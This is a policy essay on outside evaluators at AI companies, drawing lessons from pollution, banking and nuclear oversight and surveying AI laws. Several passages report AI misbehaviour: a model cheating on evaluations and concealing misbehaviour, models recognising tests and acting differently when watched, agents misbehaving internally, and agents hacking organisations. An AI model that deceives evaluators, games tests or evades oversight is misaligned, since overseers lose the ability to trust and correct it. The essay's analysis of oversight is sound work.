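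Some people say AI companies should not pay their evaluators directly. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund instead. Anthropic has endorsed this idea, which resembles a reform that researchers tested on pollution auditors in India. But a common fund would not determine which evaluators get access. In a letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators suggested that companies admit several groups and give each the same access as their own safety employees. If a company then shut out a group that criticized it, other groups would still have access.

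Companies have legitimate reasons to be careful about who gets access. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information, but giving more groups deep access gives attackers more places to look for a company's secrets.

### What tests cannot show

The tests themselves have weaknesses that better access terms would not fix. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much beyond a test's specific settings. A model that behaves well with one set of tools may behave badly when a customer connects it to email and a bank account.

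The problem grows when several agents work together. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that moving from a single model to a system and then to many agents gives results more ways to vary. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, agents together achieved things that investigators thought even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. A test of one isolated agent could easily have missed the danger.

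Testers can also miss a dangerous ability because they use poor instructions, give the model the wrong tools or run out of time. Even a test without these faults can miss rare failures. Suppose testers give a model 300 tasks and see nothing dangerous. At the usual 95% confidence level, they can conclude only that it does something dangerous in fewer than about 1% of such tasks. If customers then gave it a million tasks, the result would still be consistent with almost 10,000 dangerous cases, assuming the customers' tasks resemble the testers'.

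Test results are also less reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. If a model behaves well only in tests, running more of the same tests will make evaluators more confident but no more accurate.

METR reported that it saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and learned from OpenAI that the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from this, because a company that catches and reports open misbehaviour would probably also notice something worse. But if a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thought ordinary testing before release couldn't settle whether a model had done so, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

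Mallen thinks researchers now have fairly strong evidence that current AI systems don't cheat in pursuit of some very long-term goal beyond their immediate task. Embedded evaluators could add to that evidence by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in everyday work inside the company, where there are fewer signs of a test. But giving evaluators the same access as employees won't help much if the model can deceive employees too.

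### The use that present access serves best

Evaluators have so far been most useful for showing whether a rule is needed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. The report documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving, and in September METR's president gave written testimony to the U.S. Senate about such incidents. The weaknesses of testing matter least when the question is whether a rule is needed, because a few well-documented failures are enough to show legislators that safeguards can fail. Companies still control much of what evaluators see, so there have probably been more incidents than are known.

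The access evaluators have now is less useful for checking compliance. The tests of internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI show that outsiders can find weaknesses in a safeguard a company relies on, and METR's team at Anthropic could do more of this work. But evaluators are mostly checking promises the companies wrote themselves, and a company that was breaking a serious rule would have good reason to offer narrower access.

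Outside evaluators' findings so far are least useful for deciding how strict a rule should be. METR's estimates of how long a task one model could complete ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. A regulator who tied the length of testing to a model's abilities would get very different answers from the same test. Evaluators have been better at finding dangers than at measuring them, so the claim that access only makes regulation more precise is a poor fit for the record so far.

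A regulator deciding how long testing should last could still learn from evaluators without waiting for better science. SecureBio narrowed its work on Astra and then had only four business days for it. If evaluators had to list every test they dropped for lack of time, the regulator could see what another week would have covered.

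## Evidence from pollution control, banking and nuclear power

Embedded evaluators haven't worked at AI companies long enough to show whether access leads to better rules, but other industries have a longer record. European governments capped carbon emissions before they knew how much their factories emitted, and the United States licensed nuclear plants for more than 20 years before it stationed inspectors at them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists' experiments on factory pollution help show what better information does when penalties stay the same.

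### The European carbon market's first caps

The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005. It covered 10,800 installations, mainly power stations and factories, which emitted more than 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to ETC/ACC (2007), a research centre that worked for the European Environment Agency. For the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, each government decided how many allowances to give its own plants. Each allowance covered one tonne, and a plant that emitted more than its allowances covered had to buy more.

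When governments set these caps, they had no verified record of what each plant emitted, so they relied on estimates, many of which came from the companies. A company that estimated high could hope for more free allowances. But the market's rules required plants to report verified emissions every year, and the first reports came out in spring 2006.

They showed that governments had handed out too many allowances. In the 21 countries with working registries, installations had received 1,829.5 million allowances a year and reported emitting about 1,785.3 million tonnes in 2005, according to EWEA (2007), the European wind industry's association. That left a surplus of about 2.4%, though 849 of the 9,829 installations had yet to report. *Over-allocation or abatement* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2008) used fuller data for 2005 and 2006 and put emissions about 3% below the allowances.

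Even this small surplus cut the price sharply. On 24 April 2006, an allowance cost €30. Several countries then reported emissions well below expectations, and by 2 May the price had fallen to €11.50, according to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006). The price recovered a little that month. But companies generally couldn't carry first-phase allowances into the second phase, and by the end of 2007 the allowances were almost worthless.

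Emissions can fall below a cap because governments set it too high or because companies cut their emissions, so a surplus doesn't prove that the caps achieved nothing. A high carbon price had given companies a reason to cut for more than a year. Ellerman and Buchner tried to separate the two explanations, which is difficult because nobody knows what plants would have emitted without the market.

The first phase did produce the information governments had lacked. IEMA quoted Peter Zapfel, a European Commission official, as saying after the crash that the first annual cycle "gives us a much better fact-based platform on which to proceed". The Commission used the verified figures to cut the caps that governments proposed for 2008 to 2012, leaving the total cap about 6.5% below 2005 emissions.

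Supporters of early rules can fairly claim this as a success, since the market got better data and tighter caps within three years. But much of the data came from the duty to report, which the EU could have imposed a year or two before the first cap. That would have avoided the surplus, but the market would have started later. The loose first cap was tolerable because carbon dioxide does its damage by accumulating over decades, so governments could make up for it with a tighter cap later.

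Verified data didn't prevent the next surplus. The recession that began in 2008 cut industrial output, and the second-phase caps also turned out to be too loose, because nobody could predict from 2005 emissions how much factories would produce in 2009. In 2019, 14 years after the market opened, the EU began using an automatic trigger. If companies hold more than 833 million spare allowances between them, the EU holds some back from its auctions, and if they hold fewer than 400 million, it releases more.

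### A cap that came with monitors

Sulphur dioxide from coal-burning power plants causes much acid rain. In 1990, the US Congress passed a single law that capped these emissions and made plants install equipment to measure them continuously. The dirtiest plants had to comply from 1995 and most of the others from 2000.

Congress chose the cap before the monitors were in place, and based most allowances on the fuel each plant had burned between 1985 and 1987. But the monitors had to be running by the time plants needed allowances, so regulators could check every ton from the start. A plant that exceeded its allowances automatically owed $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and lost allowances from the following year. If a monitor stopped working, the operator had to fill the gap with an estimate, and the longer the gaps, the more pessimistic the estimate had to be.

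In 1995, the participating plants emitted about 5.3 million tons and had allowances for 8.7 million. This surplus was far larger than Europe's, but the price of allowances didn't fall to zero, because companies could save them for the tighter limits due in 2000. Many companies cut emissions early so they would have allowances to save. Cheaper low-sulphur coal from the western states also helped, so the law didn't cause the whole reduction.

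The American programme is good evidence for putting a limit and a duty of access in the same law. Congress could choose a workable cap using rough historical data, but enforcing it required precise measurements. Plants had years between the vote and the first deadline to install the measuring equipment. It was also much easier for Congress to require the equipment in advance because it knew what had to be measured.

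### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat's pollution control board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has made plants with high potential for pollution submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visits three times a year and measures what leaves the chimneys and drains. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Formally, the board can close a plant that breaks its limits and disqualify an auditor that files false reports.

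*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a thorough one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. Auditors reported that particle emissions from boiler chimneys exceeded the legal limit at only 7% of plants, but independent engineers who measured the same chimneys found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

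Working with the board, the economists changed the terms for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

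Under the new terms, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time reported more honestly where the new terms applied, so the improvement can't have come only from hiring better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new terms also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

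The board had not changed its penalties for polluters, so in this experiment better information did change plants' conduct by itself. But it did so mainly at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, probably because a manager whose plant was slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. In the past, the board had threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, compared with more than 70% of the time when a plant emitted more than ten times the limit.

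The economists tested the four changes as a package and can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. The economists also warned that the results might weaken after two years, for instance if the engineers who repeated the readings began to collude with auditors. About three in ten plants, quite possibly including some of the worst polluters, filed no audit in a given year.

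### Twice as many inspections

The board also sends its own inspectors, and the same economists tested whether more visits would help (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The board doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants, assigning the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more than before.

In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking a standard. But the board punished heavily only the extreme polluters, which emitted at least five times the limit, and it was no more likely to find them.

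Inspectors already had some idea which plants polluted most. When they chose which plants to visit, half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while a plant they expected to be among the dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues used a statistical model of how plants and inspectors behave to estimate that a visit the board chose led to three times as much pollution control as a random one. They also found that the board's information was still poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

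Here, more inspection under the same penalties changed very little. Random assignment worked well for deciding who audited a plant, because plants could no longer shop for a lenient auditor, but it worked poorly for deciding which plants to visit. A law that requires only a set number of evaluator visits to AI companies could have the same weakness. An agency would probably learn more by sending its best people where whistleblowers or past incidents suggest problems.

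### A new rule for plants that already had monitors

Researchers have struggled to measure what the American and European markets achieved because the plants inside them differ so much from those outside. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that avoided this problem in Surat, a city in Gujarat. The pollution board made 318 large coal-burning plants install continuous monitors, then randomly assigned 162 of the plants to a new market for particle emissions. The other 156 stayed under the old rules.

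Both groups had monitors, so the experiment shows what a new rule can do once the information exists. Under the old rules, the board could use the monitors' readings to decide which plants to visit, but not as the legal basis for a penalty. In the market, a plant had to hold enough permits at the end of each four-to-six-week period to cover its measured emissions, and the board could fine it for any shortfall.

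Plants in the market emitted 20–30% less than those outside it. They held enough permits 99% of the time, compared with a compliance rate of 66% under the old standards. The two rates measure different things, because the old standards limited the concentration of particles in the smoke and the market limited their total mass. The board also fined a couple of plants after the first period, which showed that it meant to enforce the rules.

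Every group in the experiment had monitors, so the results can't show whether installing them changed anything. They show that plants with monitors still had a lot of pollution to cut, and that they cut it when the readings began to cost them money. Greenstone and colleagues also estimated that the market reduced the cost of controlling a given amount of pollution by 11%.

Both sides of the argument over whether access or rules should come first can use this case. The board set its first cap with incomplete data, intending to make it about as strict as the old rules, but it turned out to be stricter. Permits still sold cheaply, so the board concluded that plants could afford to cut more and lowered the cap over the next few periods. A rules-first regulator would hope to learn this way, and the Surat board could do it within months.

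But the board needed a reliable way to measure emissions before it could make this kind of rule, though it could find out later how strict the rule should be. India had no technical standard for the monitors in about 2010. A government panel drafted one in 2013, and the market opened in 2019.

The board also had trouble with missing readings, which the factories blamed on their internet connections. It began assigning a high pollution value whenever a monitor sent no data. "Suddenly, everyone's monitors started working," Greenstone told Think Global Health. The American programme had used much the same method for sulphur dioxide.

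### Supervisors inside banks

Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent, and they have much the same access as he proposes for embedded evaluators. Three American agencies place teams in the banks they oversee to meet managers, read internal documents and follow daily operations. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, described this work in a Financial Times column that appeared in Arabic as *AI Companies Need "Close Supervision"*, and said AI companies should have something similar.

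Bank supervisors also have far more power than Amodei's evaluators. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that they can make a bank stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases can close it. She didn't know what purpose evaluators would serve without such powers, according to Phoenix's *Anthropic Proposes "Bank-Style Supervision"* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview. If an AI company chose its evaluators, limited what they saw and could ignore their conclusions, she thought they would be much like an internal compliance department.

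Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, has tested unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI. He agreed that evaluators have no veto, but said they can find risks that a developer missed and force it to make an informed decision before release. That information can help a company that wants to avoid harm, but Hill's objection applies to a company that already knows about a danger and releases the model anyway.

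#### Whether supervision makes banks safer

Supervisors pay most attention to banks that look risky, so researchers can't measure the effect of supervision just by comparing closely supervised banks with others. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found a case in which supervision fell for a reason unrelated to how risky the lenders were. In 1983, the regional office that supervised savings and loan associations (lenders that specialised in mortgages) in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff didn't move with it, and for a while the office carried out far fewer examinations.

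The lenders in those states then took more risks than similar lenders elsewhere, and more of them failed. Federal rules had not become looser only in that region, so the study is good evidence that rules lose much of their effect when few people check them. It can't show what access would do without legal powers, because the missing examiners had provided both access and legal powers. The early 1980s were also an unusually dangerous time to supervise these lenders less, since Congress had recently let them make riskier loans and property prices in Texas were about to fall.

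Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser studied more ordinary conditions in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors, even if they would be medium-sized in another. These banks held less risky loans than similar banks elsewhere, but they didn't grow more slowly or earn lower profits. If the same were true of AI companies, close supervision would harm the public less than its critics fear. However, the study compares more supervision with less, at banks where supervisors already had legal powers.

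#### Capture and inaction

Supervisors who work in the same building as bankers for years may come to see things as the bankers do, a problem known as capture. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners seemed more lenient partly because they worried about the local economy, and the study found little sign that they hoped for jobs at the banks.

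This evidence suggests that an AI inspectorate won't remove every source of leniency by paying evaluators properly and restricting their later employment. A government that depends on AI companies for tax revenue or an advantage over China might be lenient even if each of its inspectors were incorruptible. Alternating inspections between two independent teams, as American bank regulators do, would at least reveal any large difference in how strict the teams are.

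Bank regulators also rotate their examiners. One federal agency limits a lead examiner to five years at the same bank, and Hughes suggested three years for AI because the technology changes quickly. A shorter term reduces the risk of capture, but each new team has to learn the company's systems.

Supervisors can also see a problem clearly and still do too little about it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had both access and legal power, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had found serious weaknesses and had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Rules requiring a response by a fixed date might have helped, which is one reason to attach deadlines to evaluators' findings at AI companies.

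### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The United States licensed nuclear reactors long before it had resident inspectors. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a private company could run a reactor only with a federal licence. Inspectors visited from regional offices until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began placing some at plants full-time, under a programme it authorised in 1977. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Commission expanded the programme so that at least two inspectors would live near each plant and work only there.

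Resident inspectors walk through the plant, watch tests and repairs, read the operators' logs and are often the first officials on the scene when something goes wrong. Federal rules entitle them to immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees, which is almost the same standard that Amodei offered METR. The rules also forbid a plant's staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. A company must accept these terms to keep its licence.

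It's hard to say how much safer the resident inspectors made the plants. The Commission changed operator training, control rooms and emergency planning in the same period, and every plant got inspectors, so there is no comparison group. The inspectors clearly gave the Commission a view of daily practice that occasional visits could not. That matters most for habits, such as skipping a maintenance check, that leave few traces in a plant's reports.

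Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had developed over several years while inspectors worked at the site. In late 2001, the Commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of December, but agreed to let it run until February.

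The nuclear case is evidence against the claim that a government needs inside access before it can issue binding rules. It is weaker evidence that early licensing worked well, because the Commission expanded the programme after an accident showed how little it knew about operations. The government could also draw on its own experience of designing and running reactors when it wrote the first licensing rules, and no government has comparable experience of building frontier AI models.

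### Which comparisons carry over to AI

The findings about auditors' incentives carry over best, because they depend on how people respond to money and the fear of losing work. They also suggest that a common fund for paying evaluators isn't enough. Duflo and colleagues noted that a plant that chose its own auditor could still shop for a favourable one, even if the money came from a central pool. Someone other than the AI company therefore needs to assign the evaluators. The economists also suggested longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and an evaluator at an AI company would need that time.

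The unannounced second readings would be harder to copy for AI. In Gujarat, engineers measured the same pollutant at the same place and in the same way, typically ten days after the auditor. Both teams used a unit that everyone accepted, so a large gap usually meant that the auditor was wrong. An AI company could change its model within ten days. Even with the same model, two honest teams might disagree widely about how dangerous it is, since METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so much depending on how METR counted cheating. A second team could still check simpler facts, such as whether the first team ran the tests it described and whether the company released the model that team tested.

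Surat's treatment of missing readings suits cases where an AI company controls the missing evidence, such as records it has withheld. It works less well when a test is inconclusive because the science is immature. A factory owner can repair an internet connection, but a developer may have no way to stop its model from recognising a test.

The European example of setting a cap and correcting it later fits AI harms that build up gradually, such as fraud. If a rule allows too much harm in the first year, the regulator can see the damage and tighten the rule. The example is a poor guide to harms that nobody can undo.

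To correct a rule, a regulator also needs last year's measurements to still be relevant. A boiler may run for decades, so its past emissions are a fair guide to its future emissions unless the economy changes suddenly. AI companies replace their best models within months, so a regulator of AI would need to revise its rules about as often as the Surat board did. The three years between the EU's first and second phases would be far too long.

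Banking is closer to AI because a bank's risks are hard to measure, its business can change in weeks, and it may look healthy until shortly before it fails. But the studies of banks concern supervisors whose findings can lead to legal orders, so they support embedded evaluators only if someone has similar powers to act on what the evaluators find. The studies also cover hundreds of banks or more, while there are only a handful of frontier developers, so if one failed badly, researchers would have few others to compare it with.

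Factories and AI models can both behave differently during inspections, but they need different remedies. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant manager could turn on the filters for the day, and the economists recognised that this might distort the readings. Unannounced visits, the usual remedy, would also catch an AI company that behaves well only when it expects visitors. They would not catch a model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them, so evaluators would still need records of the model's everyday work.

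## How the order of steps shapes laws on AI

The law that evaluators work under determines whether they can demand such records. Legislators wrote the first AI laws before any outside evaluator worked inside an AI company, so they started with duties that companies could meet on their own. Newer bills involve evaluators earlier, and some also give officials the power to stop a model.

| Law or proposal | What comes first | What comes later | Status in early December 2026 |
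|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Disclosure and incident reports | Yearly advice on changes | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure and incident reports | Nothing fixed | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure | Outside audits | Enacted |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for auditors | Perhaps a duty to hire them | Signed, with criteria for verifiers due in May 2027 |
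| EU AI Act | Duties to assess and reduce serious risks | A detailed code, then enforcement | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Voluntary work with an outside auditor | Nothing binding | Signed by six companies |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal rules for safety plans and verifiers | Safety plans, audits, emergency orders | In a House committee while a sponsor rewrites it |
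| Anthropic's June framework | Disclosure and independent evaluation | Power to block, possibly mild at first | Proposal |
| Amodei's five principles | Access and limits together | Longer waits if an agency wants them | Proposal |

### Disclosure before limits

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model and to build in a way to shut it down. When California tried again a year later, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) quoted the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report warned that measures based on limited evidence might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

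SB 53 looks like an attempt to avoid both mistakes. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, large developers must publish safety plans, report critical incidents, and send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries give the state some view of what happens inside a company, but the company writes them and SB 53 provides no outside evaluator to check them.

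A disclosure law can also require companies to disclose the wrong things. SB 53 requires companies to report only incidents that meet a high bar, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). After AI agents hacked several organisations in the summer of 2026, Newsom asked for a wider definition that would include such losses of control. Legislators had settled on the original definition a year before the hacks, with a different kind of accident in mind.

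The law provides for corrections by requiring a state department to recommend updates every year (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). But the department can only advise, so changing the law still takes a vote.

Regulating AI through disclosure can take a long time, as New York's RAISE Act shows. More than six months before the Act was due to take effect, Amodei had decided that transparency was no longer enough.

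Illinois dealt with this problem by putting the next step in the same law. SB 315 adds a requirement for outside audits that starts after a delay. The delay gives auditors time to prepare, and legislators don't have to vote again. But because a date triggers the audits rather than a condition, they start on the same day whether the danger has grown or shrunk.

### Auditors before audits

The two laws California passed in September 2026 regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. Under AB 1405, from January 2029 auditors must register with the state before selling an audit of compliance with its AI laws, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who had major responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the past 12 months.

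SB 813 adds a voluntary upper tier of independent verification organisations, which must show the state that they know how to assess AI risks. A company that volunteers for an audit may get some protection in court. If someone sues it over harm from its model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Newsom then brought the deadlines forward. The state must publish criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

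A state that builds the auditing profession first avoids ordering audits that nobody is qualified to do. But auditors learn mostly by auditing, and few firms will hire experts for a service that no company has to buy. The laws also give verifiers no right to enter a company that doesn't want them.

Newsom therefore asked a group of experts whether frontier developers should have to host a verifier in their labs, as TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reported. In November, the group recommended requiring outside testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters reported that the group wants the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies would no longer choose who checks them. The group also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use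 to automate AI research.

California's legislators could propose AI bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and on the power to shut models down. If the legislature passed the shutdown power as an urgent measure early in 2027, officials might hold it before the state had approved any verifiers. They would then have to rely on the companies, whistleblowers or their own staff to tell them when to use it.

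### Duties before details

The European Union wrote the duties first. The AI Act's duties on the most powerful general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a few weeks after the code of practice came out. The Commission could not fine a provider for breaking them until August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The EU AI Act makes access a tool of enforcement. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model if a company's documents don't show whether the company is complying, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

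This is close to a pure rules-first approach. Legislators did not need evaluators inside the companies to write a general duty, and they gave the Commission a way to send some in later. However, the Commission could not enforce the companies' duties for the first year, and it has had its powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge whether it will use them well.

### Voluntary access

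The White House accord of September 2026 has no such powers behind it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each of the six companies. Amodei wrote that it advocated steps similar to his own commitment to embedded evaluators. *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, a law firm's account on Mondaq, described the federal approach in those weeks as favouring self-regulation over government oversight.

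A voluntary accord can give auditors access quickly because nobody has to draft a statute, which helps a government that wants information before it makes rules. But a company can narrow its auditor's access without breaking any law, and it is most likely to do so when the auditor is about to find a problem. The accord also sets no date or finding that would trigger regulation, so it lacks the stopping rule that the information-first view needs.

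### Bills that combine the steps

The framework Amodei published with his June essay would have Congress create several duties in one law. An independent evaluator would publish a review of each developer's risk reports, and developers would have to secure their whole development environment and test its defences. The government could block a dangerous release and impose fines based on a company's worldwide revenue, with higher fines for repeat violations.

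The framework is flexible about the last step. Policymakers could start with lighter regulation and adapt it as models improve and more qualified evaluators become available. This approach is sensible if someone decides in advance what would end the lighter period.

Amodei's five principles of November go further, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set out:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also publish serious incidents.
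- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or an authorised outsider would test models, and officials could block training, internal use or release under clear procedures.
- **Embedded evaluators.** These would check a company's safety measures in practice.
- **A speed limit on AI-run research.** This is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days for much stronger models.
- **Pacing.** If a model reached a certain level of capability without matching safety and security, officials could stop its training or deployment.

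The principles belong together because the last one, the pacing rule, is a trigger that depends on the tests to show how capable a model is and on the evaluators to show whether its safeguards work. If a legislature passed only the pacing rule, officials would have to decide largely on the company's word.

#### From the Obernolte and Trahan draft to the FRONTIER Act

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft AI bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), licensed auditors would have checked the largest developers every six months, with full access to records, personnel and systems. The bill would have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, $300 million over three years to oversee the audits.

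The two representatives then split the draft into 11 bills to get them through committees faster. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act. None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's three tiers of developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Developers in the top tier, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, must retain a licensed verifier, which may see unredacted records at any time.

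An auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while a verifier judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard is so broad that two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether a company meets it.

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend work on the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full written one. Renewing the 90-day order requires a new finding. The Secretary must state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer can demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order.

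Under the bill, the federal government could not use any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, officials worried about Fable might have had to explain their concern in writing and say what would satisfy them, neither of which they did in the letter that shut down Anthropic's models.

The bill has little chance of passing in its present form, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues relayed reports that Trahan might go ahead with a revised version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The revision would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI-run research.

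#### What OpenAI's blueprint leaves for later

OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 shows how a law can contain the right steps but put them in a risky order. Khan (2026) analyzed it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, and found that it specifies how federal law would displace state law (preemption) far more fully than the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors that everything else depends on.

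Congress could end the states' powers with a single sentence in a statute, but a method for measuring loss of control has to be developed, and the blueprint leaves CAISI to do that later with the companies it would evaluate. Khan warned that if Congress ended the states' powers first, state laws could disappear before the federal system worked.

Agreeing on definitions alone can take years. In 2022, Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents count. Khan thought transparency rules would be the quickest to set up, because companies and states already have templates for them.

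The blueprint would also require CAISI to evaluate models before release but not let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A short-staffed agency would miss more deadlines, so the rule's strength would depend on CAISI's budget. Khan suggested that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier labs.

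### What the two drafters would write

Suppose two people draft a law on AI testing. One wants the regulator to learn before limiting anything, and the other wants a limit from the first day. They would need many of the same clauses but would write them differently.

| Clause | Information-first draft | Rules-first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | A low one for access, which the agency can move either way, and none yet for limits | One in the statute for limits, which the agency can tighten quickly and relax slowly |
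| Review and expiry | Access continues, and the agency must propose limits by a fixed date or explain why not | Limits continue unless a scheduled review changes them |
| Reports | Full findings to the regulator, including tests left undone, and a public summary | Severe faults and breaches to the regulator at once, and a public record of compliance |
| Refused access | Daily fines, then a presumption that the missing results are bad | No release until the testers have had their time |
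| State law | States stay free to act until federal tests work | A federal minimum at once, which states may exceed |

#### Thresholds

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds for computing power and money but never lower them, which protects small developers as large training runs get cheaper. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years, and changes take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

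But if someone trained a dangerous model with half the threshold, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover the next developer that did the same. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object, and it can also designate a powerful model that falls below the threshold.

A drafter who wants the law to gather information before setting rules has more reason to let the agency lower the threshold, because it determines which companies the regulator learns about. A drafter who wants to set rules first would worry more that lowering the threshold could suddenly impose a costly limit on small companies, and might let the agency lower it only for reporting and access.

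#### Review and expiry

Under the June draft, the duties on developers and the main freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The effect of such a sunset clause depends heavily on what happens if Congress does nothing. Here, the country would have lost its federal rules, and the states would have had to start regulating again after three years without practice.

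Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to the freeze for a different reason, its length. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

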